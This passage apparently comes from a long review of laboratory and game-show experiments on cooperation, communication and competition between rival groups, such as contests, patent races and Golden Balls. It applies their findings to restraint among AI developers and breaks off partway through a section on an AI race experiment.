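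This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from ten sessions. Players in the peaceful sessions may also have credited their rivals with understanding because the rivals had already stopped giving. Other experiments on the same game varied how much the rival team gave, and players gave more when it gave more. This supports the claim that teams respond to each other, but doesn't show which remarks, if any, make a truce more likely.

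### Helping the team without harming the other

In the game described so far, a player can help her team only by hurting the other team. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate” as Motives for Individual Participation*, added a fund that helps a player's own team without affecting the other team.

In the example, a gift to this fund would still cost a player 2 points and earn each member of her team 1, but the rivals would lose nothing. If all six players gave to it, each would earn 6 points, more than the 5 they earn when nobody gives. A player who chooses the harmful fund instead earns no more for herself or her team and only lowers the rivals' earnings.

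Almost all of the players' contributions went to the harmless fund. When teams could talk before choosing, they gave more to that fund but not to the harmful one. Much of the damage from talk in the original game may therefore be a side effect of loyalty to one's own team. In a repeated version with the same team size, adding the harmless fund significantly reduced conflict between the teams.

Members of real rival groups may be less forgiving than students an experimenter has just divided into teams. In *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm (2015) used the game with football fans and supporters of political parties. Most were still reluctant to harm the other side. Hostility influenced choices more when people could express it by withholding help.

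In another experiment, players could also contribute to a fund they shared with a second group. After talking within their own group, they kept almost nothing for themselves and tried to coordinate their contributions to the shared fund with the other group. Talk within a group may therefore strengthen whatever cooperation its members see as worthwhile, and it does the most harm when the only way to help the group is to beat its rivals.

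An AI company's staff may have both options. Work on making a product more reliable can help the company without hurting its rivals, while work aimed at overtaking a rival may lead the rival to speed up too. The difference is less clear than in the laboratory, since a more reliable product can also take customers from rivals.

### Why groups compete more than individuals

Researchers have also studied whether people behave differently when they act as a group. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) combined 130 comparisons of groups and individuals, mostly from two-sided games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and found that groups were generally more competitive towards each other than individuals were. Psychologists call this the discontinuity effect. It was larger when the two sides' interests conflicted more sharply and when the members of a group decided together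 instead of separately.

Wildschut and Insko (2025), in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, list five explanations. One is fear. People trust a group less than an individual, and in a prisoner's dilemma it makes sense to defect against someone who will probably defect. The other four concern greed:

- Members can support each other in a selfish choice.
- Members can hide in the group and avoid blame.
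- Members may feel that they ought to put their own group first.
- Members can tell themselves that they are being selfish for the others' sake.

In the team table, both fear and greed give a team reason to give. If the rivals give, a team that also gives earns 3 points per member instead of 2, which is the motive of fear. If the rivals hold back, giving earns it 6 points per member instead of 5, which is the motive of greed.

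Some researchers have offered a less emotional explanation, that groups discuss the game and so understand better that defecting earns more. Proponents of the discontinuity effect concluded in a review that fear and greed fitted the evidence better. Goren and Bornstein's results also suggest that understanding can reduce defection in a long game, since the peaceful teams more often discussed how both sides could gain by holding back.

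Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015), in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, tested the idea that members feel they ought to favour their own group. They had 236 female students play one round of a prisoner's dilemma after talking to the other player for a minute over a video link. Some played for themselves, and others played for a team of three that would share its earnings, against a member of the other team. Half the students expected to discuss their choice afterwards with the two people on their own side of the laboratory.

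| | Share who competed when playing for themselves | Share who competed when playing for a team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected to discuss their choice | 14 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Expected to leave separately, with their choice private | 17 per cent | 26 per cent |

Team members and individuals differed by a d of about 0.9 when players had to answer for their choices and about 0.25 when they did not. The smaller difference was not statistically significant, and the evidence that having to answer for a choice widens the gap was barely significant. Both values compare averages of pairs, so they aren't directly comparable with Balliet's 1.01.

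About half of the team members thought their teammates wanted them to compete, whether or not their choices were private. They may have been wrong, since nobody had asked the teammates and players could not talk to them before choosing. Discussion might reveal that teammates would welcome a truce, or it might turn a vague expectation into an instruction to compete. A delegate who bargains for a group could face the same pressure to compete.

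Wildschut and Insko then studied rivals of unequal strength, using 398 students who each made one choice without talking to anyone. Some thought they were acting alone, and others thought they belonged to a group of about ten that would decide by majority vote. In some games, one side's choice changed the other's earnings by twice as much as the reverse, and in others one side had twice as much control over its own earnings. Students who thought they were in a group competed more than those who thought they were alone, by about the same amount whether the sides were equal or unequal. The stronger side competed more than the weaker side or equally matched players.

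Nobody talked in this experiment, so talk cannot explain the difference. The participants were also barely groups, since members never met and the experimenters never counted the votes. Wildschut and Insko finished the experiment before preregistration was common in the field, so they did not preregister it.

Most of these games had only two sides, and many lasted one round. Goren and Bornstein note that groups can cooperate when they expect to keep meeting, as four of their ten pairs did. The 2003 meta-analysis found a smaller gap between groups and individuals when the experimenter had the opponent return whatever it received than when the opponent always cooperated, which suggests that groups are especially willing to exploit a rival that will not retaliate.

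### Talk between teams

Talking to rivals helps groups less than it helps individuals. In the 2003 meta-analysis, the gap in cooperation between groups and individuals was larger when participants could communicate freely. Groups may be slower to believe a friendly message and more willing to exploit a rival they do believe. In a 1994 experiment, fear and greed came up more often in discussions between groups than in discussions between individuals.

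How well talk works should therefore depend on whether a team competes out of fear or greed. If members earned only 4 points each, instead of 6, for beating a team that holds back, and the rest of the table stayed the same, a team that trusted its rivals would prefer a truce. Fear would then be the only reason to compete. This is the coordination game described earlier, played by teams. If members still earned 6 points for beating a team that holds back, but only 1 when both teams compete, a team would give in to a rival that was sure to compete, and greed would be the only reason to attack. Game theorists call this a game of chicken.

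Bornstein and Gilula (2003), in *Between-Group Communication and Conflict Resolution in Assurance and Chicken Games*, studied both games with teams of three. Members talked among themselves, met the other team, and talked among themselves again. Each member then decided privately whether to contribute. In the Assurance game, where the motive to compete is fear, all the groups achieved the best outcome for everyone.

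A rival team's promise to hold back, if believed, can remove a team's fear but not its greed, because the team then has even more reason to attack. The intergroup prisoner's dilemma involves both motives, so in a single round, as in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, such a promise gives selfish players no reason to hold back.

The order of talks may matter too. After meeting their rivals, the teams in Bornstein and Gilula's experiment returned to their own rooms, where members could remind each other of the agreement or persuade each other to break it. This private discussion did not prevent peace when fear was the only motive, but greed would give members more reason to break the agreement. *Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games* reports that, in a related contest for a prize, talk within teams made competition more aggressive and lowered earnings, while talk between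 teams made competition less destructive and raised earnings.

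## Contests and patent races in which players can talk

A contest is a game in which players spend money they cannot get back to raise their chance of winning a prize. Economists use contests to model lobbying, lawsuits and wars, and two AI companies racing to launch the same kind of product are in much the same position.

Most experiments use the lottery contest, which works like a raffle. Each player buys tickets, a computer draws one, and its owner wins, so a player's chance of winning is her share of all the tickets. If Anna spends x, Ben spends y and the prize is worth V, she can expect to earn

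V × x / (x + y) − x.

She earns the most by spending √(yV) − y. With a prize of 100, her best reply looks like this:

| Ben spends | Anna's best reply |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 |
| 9 | 21 |
| 25 | 25 |
| 64 | 16 |
| 100 or more | 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players spend 25. Together they use up half the prize, yet each has the same even chance of winning as if both had spent 1. But if Ben spends only 1, Anna can expect a profit of 81 by spending 9 and only 49 by matching him. Like Hardin's pasture, the game is a social dilemma only in the looser sense that both players are tempted to spend more than is good for them.

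When n players compete for a prize worth V, each spends V(n − 1)/n² in equilibrium. Suppose the contest repeats and the players agree to spend nothing, and to return to the equilibrium for good if anyone breaks the agreement. Someone who breaks it takes almost the whole prize once. The agreement can hold among selfish players if the chance of another round is at least n/(n + 1).

| Players | Each spends, for a prize of 100 | Each earns by competing | Each earns if nobody spends | Lowest chance of another round at which restraint can hold |
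| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 67 per cent |
| 3 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 75 per cent |
| 5 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 83 per cent |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 91 per cent |

Restraint is harder in larger groups, because a player who breaks the agreement has more to gain at once and less to lose later.

### Spending more than the theory predicts

People in contest experiments usually spend more than the equilibrium amount. Sheremeta's 2013 survey, *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, put the median excess at 72 per cent. With two players and a prize of 100, that means each spends 43 instead of 25 and earns 7 on average instead of 25. Sheremeta's later review, *Experimental Research on Contests* (2018), reports that participants in some experiments lost money on average, and that almost 80 per cent spent more than predicted in one typical experiment.

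One explanation for overspending in contests is that people enjoy winning. Sheremeta tested this in 2010 by having people compete for money and then for no prize. Those who paid just to be declared the winner also spent more when there was money to win. This fits the explanation, but people who misunderstood the game might also have overspent in both contests. Other researchers attribute the overspending to mistakes, and Sheremeta later found that impulsive people overspent more.

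Players may also care about finishing ahead of their rival. A player who cares only about the gap between her earnings and her rival's behaves as if the prize were twice as large, and would spend 50 in the example. For rivalry alone to bring her spending to 43, she must dislike each point her rival earns 72 per cent as much as she likes a point of her own. That is a lot of spite towards an anonymous stranger, so rivalry probably doesn't explain all of the excess spending.

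Players don't overspend in every kind of contest. In rank-order tournaments, where the best result wins but luck affects the results, average effort is close to the theoretical prediction, according to Sheremeta (2013). Even in lottery contests, spending changes roughly as predicted. People spend more for larger prizes, and weaker players cut back when they face a stronger one.

### When two rivals can talk

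In *Communication and Conflict Management* (Eisenkopf 2015), pairs of students in Konstanz played 50 rounds of a contest. Every round, each player received 1,000 points, worth half a euro, and could spend any of them on the contest. In equilibrium, each would spend 250. After the round, both players saw what the other had spent. Some pairs could chat on screen for a minute before each of rounds 11 to 25, then had to play the remaining rounds without communicating.

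Some pairs competed for 1,000 points in every round. Other pairs competed for a single 50,000-point prize, which went to the winner of one round that the computer picked at the end. The table shows average spending per round. A pair counts as settled if its average spending in the last five rounds was 1 point or less.

| | Rounds 1 to 10 | Rounds 11 to 25 | Rounds 26 to 50 | Pairs settled at the end |
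| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many prizes, never talked | 275 | 227 | 198 | 1 of 14 |
| Many prizes, talked in rounds 11 to 25 | 260 | 32 | 29 | 10 of 14 |
| One prize, never talked | 226 | 223 | 239 | 1 of 13 |
| One prize, talked in rounds 11 to 25 | 240 | 51 | 63 | 4 of 13 |

Most pairs agreed in their first minute of chat to spend as little as possible, and spending fell by more than three-quarters. It stayed low for 25 rounds after the chat closed. Eisenkopf had reason to expect a less lasting effect, because contributions in Isaac and Walker's public goods games fell after talk ended, and he thought an experiment by Fonseca and Normann (2012) on sellers who compete on price also pointed to a limited long-term effect.

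These agreements were fairly easy to keep. A player who spent 1 point while her rival spent nothing won 1,000 points for certain instead of half the time, an average gain of 499. If the pair then went back to spending 250 each, she earned an average of 250 less in every later round, so she came out ahead only if she broke the agreement in one of the last two rounds. Her rival would also know at once who had broken it.

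The single prize made agreements harder to reach. Among all the pairs that could talk, including two groups that could also chat with a third person, 97.5 per cent of those with many prizes had settled by the end of the chat rounds, compared with 74 per cent of those with one prize. These figures leave out the few pairs that had settled before they could talk. At the end of the game the figures were 70 and 42 per cent. Among pairs that settled while they could talk, the agreement lasted in 72 per cent of those with many prizes and 59 per cent of those with one, a gap that chance could explain.

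Eisenkopf's explanation is that people want equal results as well as equal chances. With many prizes, two players who spend the same amount each win about half of them, and some pairs made sure of an equal split by taking turns to spend a single point. With one prize, one player gets everything even if both keep their word. AI developers who believe that the first to build a very powerful system will have a lasting advantage think they are competing for a single prize.

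In both settings, the third person lost 1 point for every 4 points the contestants spent. Letting her join their chat, with or without the power to fine them, did not reduce spending any further. The contestants had already settled most contests by talking to each other, so she had little room to improve the outcome. Only about one in ten of those who could impose fines threatened to.

Pairs that had fought harder in the first ten rounds also spent slightly more later, even after they had talked. Eisenkopf takes this as an effect of the earlier conflict, but he did not assign pairs to fight hard or gently, so the difference may only show that some people were more aggressive throughout. He also points out that his students had no serious grudge against each other, and suggests recruiting players from hostile groups.

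Contact has less effect when players can't negotiate. In *Identity, Communication, and Conflict*, Chowdhury, Dimova and Fromell (2023) had British and immigrant participants in the UK compete in pairs. Letting them tell their rival a personal characteristic of their choice did not significantly change the average level of conflict, but it changed how players spread their fighting over time.

### When teams can talk among themselves

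In the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, talk inside a team mostly made the conflict worse. Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2015), in *Asymmetric and Endogenous Within-Group Communication in Competitive Coordination Games*, found the same in a contest. Two teams of three students competed over 30 rounds, and each member of the winning team received 60 francs, the experiment's currency. A team's strength was the smallest amount any member spent, so anything the others spent above that amount was wasted.

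This rule should have made restraint easier. If nobody can talk, any spending from 0 to 15 francs per player can be an equilibrium, because no member gains by spending more than her teammates. If teammates can talk, they can raise their spending together, and two teams that each act as a single player should both end up spending 15 francs per player.

| Who could chat with their teammates | Average spending per player | Average earnings per player |
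| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither team | 11.2 | 18.8 |
| Both teams | 20.1 | 9.9 |
| One team: the team that could chat | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| One team: the team that could not | 11.3 | 12.0 |

If nobody had spent anything, each player would have earned 30. Talk helped teammates match each other's spending, so they wasted less within the team, but they spent more than in any equilibrium. Players often urged each other in chat to spend more in order to win, and those who sent such messages spent more.

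Cason and colleagues then let teams vote on whether to open a chat, which opened only if all three members agreed. In the first vote, 65 of 72 players said yes, and 17 of 24 teams got a chat. Ten rounds later, after seeing how the contest went, 68 of 72 said yes. Only one of the 17 teams that had a chat gave it up.

Cason and colleagues compare the choice of whether to chat to a prisoner's dilemma, since in theory a team never does worse by talking, yet both teams would earn more if neither could talk. The measured earnings fit this comparison less well. Against a silent rival, a team earned 22.7 if it could talk and 18.8 if it could not. Against a rival that could talk, it earned 9.9 if it could talk and 12.0 if it could not. Neither difference was statistically significant, so players probably voted to chat for reasons other than higher earnings. Cason and colleagues suggest that people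 simply like to talk, or that chatting makes them feel part of a group.

*Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games* reports that letting groups talk to their rivals reverses the effect of talk within groups. In *Communication in intergroup conflicts* (Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori, 2012), groups spent significantly more when members could talk only among themselves than when no one could talk, and significantly less when they could also talk to the other group. Groups that could talk openly avoided conflict by taking turns at winning. Taking turns requires a repeated contest, so it would not help in a race that can be won only once.

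### When only the leaders talk

Companies and states usually negotiate through a few people at the top. Heine and Riedl (2025), in *Let’s (Not) Escalate This! Leadership and Communication in a Group Contest*, studied this with 360 participants in Maastricht. Two teams of four competed over 15 rounds for 480 tokens per member. A team's chance of winning depended on its total spending, and equilibrium spending was 120 tokens per team.

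In most conditions, one member of each team, the leader, spent first, and her teammates saw the amount before deciding how much to spend themselves. In some of these conditions, the two leaders could chat privately for 45 seconds beforehand. Heine and Riedl also varied whether the winning team split the prize equally or its leader received all of it and shared it out as she liked.

Having leaders tended to increase spending, because followers spent more when their leader did. Talk between the leaders reduced spending when teams split the prize equally, but not when the leader decided how to divide it. These leaders gave larger shares to followers who had spent more, which encouraged everyone to spend.

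A likely reason is that a truce between leaders affects followers only through what their own leader spends. If followers expect a reward for effort, they have a reason to spend regardless of what the leaders agreed. The heads of two AI companies could have the same problem if they agreed to slow down but kept paying their staff for being first. This is an inference, since the experiment did not separate the followers' motives, and it had only nine pairs of teams in each condition.

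### Races with several steps

In a patent race, unlike a single contest, early work can put one side ahead, and both sides can see the gap. In the multi-stage race that Sheremeta describes, players compete in a series of small contests, and the first to win a set number of them takes the prize.

Suppose Anna and Ben compete for a prize of 100, which goes to the first to win two steps, and each step is a lottery contest. If they have one win each, the last step is an ordinary contest for 100, in which each spends 25 and expects to earn 25. If Anna leads by one win to none, she gets 100 if she wins the next step and drops back to an expected 25 if she loses, so she has 75 at stake. Ben has only 25 at stake, since a win only brings him level. Players in such a contest spend in proportion to their stakes, so Anna spends three times as much as Ben. The amounts below come from working back to the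 start in this way. Earnings at each step exclude earlier spending.

| Position | Spends on this step | Earns if both compete | Earns if neither ever spends | Earns by breaking the truce at this step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No wins each | 16.4 | 18.0 | 50 | 67.2 |
| Ahead by one win | 14.1 | 67.2 | 75 | 100 |
| Behind by one win | 4.7 | 1.6 | 25 | 25 |
| One win each | 25 | 25 | 50 | 100 |

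(If nobody spends, a coin decides the step. The last column assumes that the rival spends nothing on this step and that both compete from then on.)

Players compete hardest when they are level near the end of a race, and less hard once one of them pulls ahead. Experiments mostly support this. In one of the first experiments on races, in 2002, Daniel Zizzo found that players spent more on a step the more progress they had made. According to Sheremeta, later studies of races and similar contests found that effort falls as the gap between the players grows, and that the player with the advantage tends to win.

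Followers may give up less easily than the theory predicts, so a leader may be wrong to count on discouraging a rival. In some two-player contests where one side moves first, the second mover tries to even up the chances of winning instead of maximising her earnings. Sheremeta uses this to explain why several experiments found no advantage in moving first.

Both players would gain from a truce at every stage. At the start, a truce is worth 32 more to each player than competing. Once one player is ahead, it is worth about 23 more to the follower and only 8 more to the leader. On these numbers, the best time to agree is before anyone has a lead, and a leader has good reason to treat a follower's offer to pause as self-serving. The leader would gain more from a truce if the race could end in disaster for both, as in the collective-risk games, but spending carries no such risk in this model.

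A race also lacks the main deterrent that Eisenkopf's pairs faced, which was up to 39 more rounds in which the other player could punish a broken agreement. A player who breaks a truce on the deciding step of a race wins, and there is no later round in which to respond. She gains 50 by doing so when the players are level at the end, compared with 17 at the start, so the temptation is greatest when punishment is impossible. Talk that worked in repeated contests may therefore be much less effective in a race with a finish line. It could still work if people dislike breaking promises, or if the same parties expect to meet again in other matters.

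### Collusion and restraint

In many contests, the organiser wants the players to compete hard. If two salespeople competing for a bonus agree to take it easy, each still has an even chance of winning and both work less, but their employer loses sales. Economists call this collusion. Eisenkopf lists Harbring's (2006) experiment on incentive schemes among those in which talk between rivals reduced their spending. The pairs in Konstanz also agreed to compete less, but there the outsider gained.

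Whether talk inside teams benefits the players also depends on the contest. As Cason and colleagues note, Sutter and Strassmair (2009) also found that talk within teams raised effort in a tournament between teams, but in that design the extra effort raised earnings and efficiency. In the contest with the weakest-member rule, extra effort only used up money.

Markets are the best-known case. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them 4 dollars, to 100 customers who will each pay up to 10. If both charge 10, each sells 50 and earns 300 dollars. A shop that drops its price to 9 sells to all 100 customers and earns 500. If the shops keep undercutting each other, the price falls until neither earns much. An agreement to hold the price at 10 is as tempting to break as an agreement to spend nothing on a contest, and it can fail for the same reasons. A shop can give secret discounts,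 a newcomer can open across the street, or the two can quarrel over who gets which customers. Aumann's objection also applies to a shop's promise to keep its price up.

The two kinds of agreement affect outsiders differently. When the shops keep their word, each customer pays up to 6 dollars more than she would if they competed. When a pair in Konstanz stopped spending 250 points each, the third person was 125 points better off every round. If the pair's spending had produced something useful to her, such as research, their agreement would have left her worse off. Sheremeta makes a similar point about patent races, where the extra research that rivalry brings may benefit society.

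If AI developers agreed to slow their work, they might delay useful products and also lower the risk of an accident, so outsiders may disagree about whether to call the agreement a cartel or a truce. That distinction matters less for whether rivals can reach an agreement and keep it, so experiments on collusion are relevant evidence even when the experimenters hoped collusion would fail. It matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to allow the talks, because a company that wants less competition and a company that fears a disaster may propose exactly the same limits.

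## Experiments with executives, officials, delegates and large stakes

The students in Konstanz who kept their truces gave up very little, since breaking one gained a player about 25 cents in that round. Burton-Chellew and West note in *Correlates of cooperation in a one-shot high-stakes televised prisoners' dilemma* that critics of laboratory games object to both low stakes and unrepresentative student samples. Most players also decide only for themselves, while a chief executive or minister decides for other people and has to answer to them.

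### Executives and political elites

Fehr and List (2004), in *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives*, ran the same experiment with 76 chief executives of Costa Rican coffee mills, recruited through their industry's annual conference, and with 126 students. Two anonymous players started with 10 tokens each. One could send tokens to the other, and the experimenter tripled whatever she sent. The receiver then decided how much to send back. Both ended with 10 if the sender kept everything, but if she sent all 10, the receiver held 40 and could split them equally, leaving each with 20. A selfish receiver would return nothing, however, so a selfish sender who expected this would send nothing.

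The sender also named the amount she wanted back. In one version of the game, she could attach a threat, which cost the receiver 4 tokens if he returned less than she asked for. A selfish sender should always use the threat, because it can make a selfish receiver return up to 4 tokens.

The executives sent more than the students and returned more, so they earned a larger share of what was available. In both groups, receivers returned the least when the sender used the threat, and the most when she could have used it and chose not to. Using the threat substantially reduced senders' earnings, but 60 per cent of the executives and 80 per cent of the students still used it.

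The executives may have been more trusting because of their jobs, but there are other possible reasons. Their tokens were worth 2 dollars each and the students' 20 cents, because Fehr and List wanted both groups to take the game seriously. The executives also knew that the other player came from their own industry. The threatened penalty was only 4 tokens, when a receiver could hold 40, so the result is weak evidence about penalties large enough to make cheating unprofitable.

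Nobody could talk, and the only message was the number the sender asked for. The experiment therefore shows that executives can be more cooperative than students, but not whether talk affects them more or less than it affects students. Fehr and List mention earlier experiments with Chinese managers and with traders from the Chicago Board of Trade, but these studied incentives at work and investment decisions.

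Kertzer made a broader comparison of political elites and ordinary citizens, which Guntermann and Lenz (2022) describe in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*. He collected experiments that researchers had run in parallel on both groups and estimated how differently the groups responded in each. If a warning raised support for a treaty by 20 points among citizens and by 12 among officials, for example, the difference would be 8 points. Only 19 of the 162 differences were statistically significant after a correction for running so many tests. Guntermann and Lenz found that this result survived many robustness tests.

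A difference that is not significant may still be large, however, because elite samples tend to be small. Suppose an experiment has 200 officials and 2,000 citizens, half of each group hears the warning, and about half of everyone supports the treaty. The warning's effects on the two groups would have to differ by about 15 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant, even before the correction. Guntermann and Lenz also raise the question of manipulation checks, which test whether participants noticed what the experimenter had changed. If neither group noticed, they would appear to respond alike. Kertzer's comparison is therefore better evidence that elites and citizens respond in the same direction than that they respond by the same amount. It also concerns political decisions and attitudes, which may differ from behavior in a game played for money.

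### Playing on behalf of others

Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, had 630 students at German universities play the collective-risk game with a 90 per cent risk of loss. In some sessions six students played individually, in others eighteen did, and in the rest eighteen students formed six "countries" of three. One representative from each country contributed from its pooled 120 euros while the other two members watched. The target was always half of the group's money, and every group played three games.

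| Groups of 15 that reached the target | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six individuals | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Eighteen individuals | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Six representatives | 5 | 9 | 10 |

With so few groups, most of these gaps could be due to chance. The amounts contributed are clearer evidence. In game 1, representatives gave significantly less, relative to the target, than six individuals did. Elections cannot explain this, because a computer had picked the representatives at random. Unlike the individuals, the representatives were deciding for other people, who were watching them, and handled three times as much money. Milinski and colleagues cite earlier psychological research that found that representing a group makes people more competitive and leads them to expect more competition from others. This also fits Wildschut's result for team members who had to answer to their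 teammates.

After games 1 and 2, each country voted on whether to keep its representative. The representatives voters kept after game 1 had given less than those they removed, but there was no such difference after game 2. In most sessions, candidates wrote pledges that only their own country could read. Winning candidates were more likely than losing candidates to have pledged less than their fair share, though the difference was significant only after game 2.

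Voters mostly chose candidates whose pledges were like their own. Players who had made fair pledges cast 79 per cent of their votes for fair candidates, and players who had made selfish pledges cast 71 per cent of theirs for selfish ones. The winners generally kept their pledges, so those who had made selfish pledges gave less.

In most experiments on communication, keeping a promise helps everyone, but these candidates made their promises to their own voters, and keeping them sometimes hurt the other countries. A chief executive who has promised investors that the company will be first to market has made a similar commitment and may find it hard to convince rivals that she will hold back.

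Milinski and colleagues call the selfish players extortioners, because they gave less than their share, often got the others to make up the difference, and earned more. They suggest that such players, by refusing to raise their contributions, led fair players to raise theirs and so helped to avert the loss. Fair players did raise their contributions over the three games, while selfish players hardly did. But whenever a group reaches its target although some members have paid less than their share, others must have paid more, whatever their reasons. All but one of the 135 games included a selfish player, so there was no good comparison with groups that had none. The strategy also failed in 46 per cent of the games, because the others did not make up the difference.

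### Talking over a jackpot

In the final of the British television show *Golden Balls*, two contestants who had not met before the show talked briefly and then secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. *Split or Steal* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) analysed the choices of 574 finalists. The average jackpot was £13,416, and 21 per cent of finalists played for more than a year's median earnings in Britain.

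Overall, 53 per cent of finalists split. The share fell from 73 per cent for jackpots of up to £500 to about 45 per cent, and above about £1,500 a larger jackpot made no detectable difference. If a finalist is playing for £20,000 and thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that her partner will split, she can expect £4,500 from splitting and £9,000 from stealing. Splitting therefore costs her £4,500 on average, about eleven weeks of median earnings, and nearly half of the finalists in that position still split.

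If people keep their word because letting someone down feels as bad as losing some fixed sum, cooperation should have kept falling as the jackpot grew. It stopped falling, which suggests that the discomfort grows with the amount taken from the other person. But the finalists were also choosing in front of millions of viewers, and some may have worried more about looking greedy when the sum was larger.

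Other evidence suggests that stakes matter less than one might expect. *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games* (2003) studied a similar American show, *Friend or Foe*, and found that almost half of the contestants cooperated whether they were playing for 200 dollars or more than 10,000. According to van den Assem and colleagues, most experiments that raised stakes to as much as several months' wages also found no effect on behaviour.

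Van den Assem and colleagues argue that people judge a sum by what they might have been playing for. A few hundred pounds is a lot for a laboratory experiment, but it seemed like "peanuts" to finalists who had hoped for tens of thousands. In the early episodes, when contestants had little idea what a normal jackpot was, doubling the largest possible jackpot raised cooperation by more than 12 percentage points, with the actual jackpot held constant. If this is right, small sums in the laboratory may seem serious to players who have nothing larger to compare them with. A company used to spending billions might easily be generous with an amount that would ruin a smaller firm.

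Every pair on *Golden Balls* talked, so we cannot use the show to measure how much talk raised cooperation. Its cooperation rate of 53 per cent is between the rates for silent pairs (24 per cent) and freely talking pairs (77 per cent) in Amsterdam, but the games differed in payoffs and audience as well as stakes.

About half of the show's finalists explicitly promised to split, and they were about 31 percentage points more likely to split than similar finalists who made no such promise. Promising predicted splitting better than any other characteristic that van den Assem and colleagues measured. They do not claim that promising caused people to split, since those who already meant to split may have been more willing to promise. They also cite a study of a Dutch show by Belot and colleagues, in which promises predicted cooperation if contestants volunteered them but not if the host asked for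 them. The promises that Dawes's experimenters demanded in 1977 did not predict cooperation either.

The wording of a statement also matters. Van den Assem and colleagues did not count remarks such as "you can trust me" or "I came here to split" as promises, because the speaker had not said what she would do. *Malleable Lies* (2019) examined such remarks more closely with data from a high-stakes television game of the same kind. It starts from the idea that people who plan to defect prefer not to lie outright, so they choose words they can later claim were true. Consistent with this, contestants whose statements were conditional or only implied cooperation were less likely to cooperate.

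The finding about implied commitments probably applies to official statements, which are often vague, but the finding about conditions may not. A contestant who says "I'll split if you do" can't check what the other player will do before she chooses, so the condition mainly gives her an excuse. A government that promises to limit its AI projects if others do may be able to find out whether they have. Its condition could then be a genuine part of the offer, and its promise the kind a conditional cooperator would make.

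### Why listeners did not respond to promises

Promises on *Golden Balls* were informative, but finalists who heard one were 8 percentage points less likely to split, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Van den Assem and colleagues conclude that contestants probably could not predict what their opponents would do, or did not try.

The payoffs suggest another explanation. A finalist on *Golden Balls* whose opponent steals gets nothing either way, so stealing pays more only if the opponent splits. Unlike defecting in Amsterdam, stealing therefore cannot protect her, and the only financial motive for it is greed. A believable promise to split makes stealing more attractive, as it does between teams that compete out of greed. A conditional cooperator might still want to repay the promise, and the two effects could roughly cancel out. A finalist who expects her opponent to steal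 may also split just to look good on television, since she loses no money by doing so.

Contestants may learn to read each other with experience. *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games* found that contestants on *Friend or Foe* who could have seen earlier episodes cooperated when they had reason to expect cooperation. Van den Assem and colleagues looked for a similar change on *Golden Balls* but found none. Outside observers also seem to find it hard to judge strangers. Van den Assem and colleagues cite an experiment by Belot and colleagues in which people watched clips of the Dutch show and estimated each contestant's chance of cooperating. Their estimates were only 7 points higher for cooperators than for defectors, compared with 37 points among the players in Amsterdam, who had talked to each other.

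In the show's opening rounds, contestants voted each other off and often lied about how much money they held. Finalists were about 21 percentage points less likely to split with an opponent who had voted against them, though only 28 finalists were in this position. An opponent's lies made no detectable difference, perhaps because everyone expected them, as poker players expect bluffing. Rivals used to exaggeration in each other's public statements might likewise forgive it more easily than a direct attempt to shut them out of a market.

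People can also use firm public statements to resist a compromise. *Standing United or Falling Divided* (van Dolder, van den Assem and colleagues, 2015) studied a game show in which three contestants had to agree on how to assign three unequal shares of a large sum. Those who announced that they would not back down did well compared with the others but did not take home larger amounts. Contestants who had contributed more to the jackpot claimed larger shares and conceded less. Companies that have contributed unequally to a technology could have similar disputes over who should give up most to make it safe.

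The show's contestants were more varied than a typical student sample. The 9 per cent who were students split about as often as comparable finalists, but there were too few of them to rule out a difference of 15 percentage points in either direction. Contestants also had to apply, pass an audition and survive two votes. *Coöperatie in spelshows*, by van den Assem and van Dolder, presents game shows as a complement to laboratory experiments and field data, because the stakes are larger than experimenters can afford but researchers cannot control who takes part or what they say.

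### Stakes that no experiment has offered

None of the experiments described so far put players' savings, companies or lives at risk, and researchers could not ethically run one that did. Even on *Golden Balls*, a finalist who left with nothing had lost only potential winnings. The results are hard to extrapolate to higher stakes, because raising the stakes can make cooperation either easier or harder.

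Doubling a jackpot doubles both what a finalist can gain by stealing and what the pair loses if both steal. In a race to build a powerful AI system, either the prize or the possible disaster can grow without the other. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game with an uncertain threshold, a loss ten times as large would make full cooperation an equilibrium, but not if the expensive chips also cost ten times as much.

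People may also stop comparing average losses when their lives are at stake. A player who pays 20 euros to remove a 10 per cent chance of losing 40 has made a poor bargain, but few people would say the same about a 10 per cent chance of dying. Fear of dying could make restraint easier. It could also make restraint harder if a developer believes that a rival's success would be as dangerous as an accident, because she would then see no safe outcome in holding back. In these games, players were always safe if enough of them cooperated.

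## Experiments, exercises and simulations modelled on AI development

Some researchers have built games that resemble AI development more closely. They have paid strangers to race each other online, had experts play presidents and chief executives around a table, and used language models, the programs behind chatbots, as players.

### A race between two companies

Earlier experiments on patent races tested how hard people compete. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also tested how much risk they accept. Participants played online in pairs, each as a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, a player chose Safe development, which moved her one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved her 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points each round, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and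 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe.

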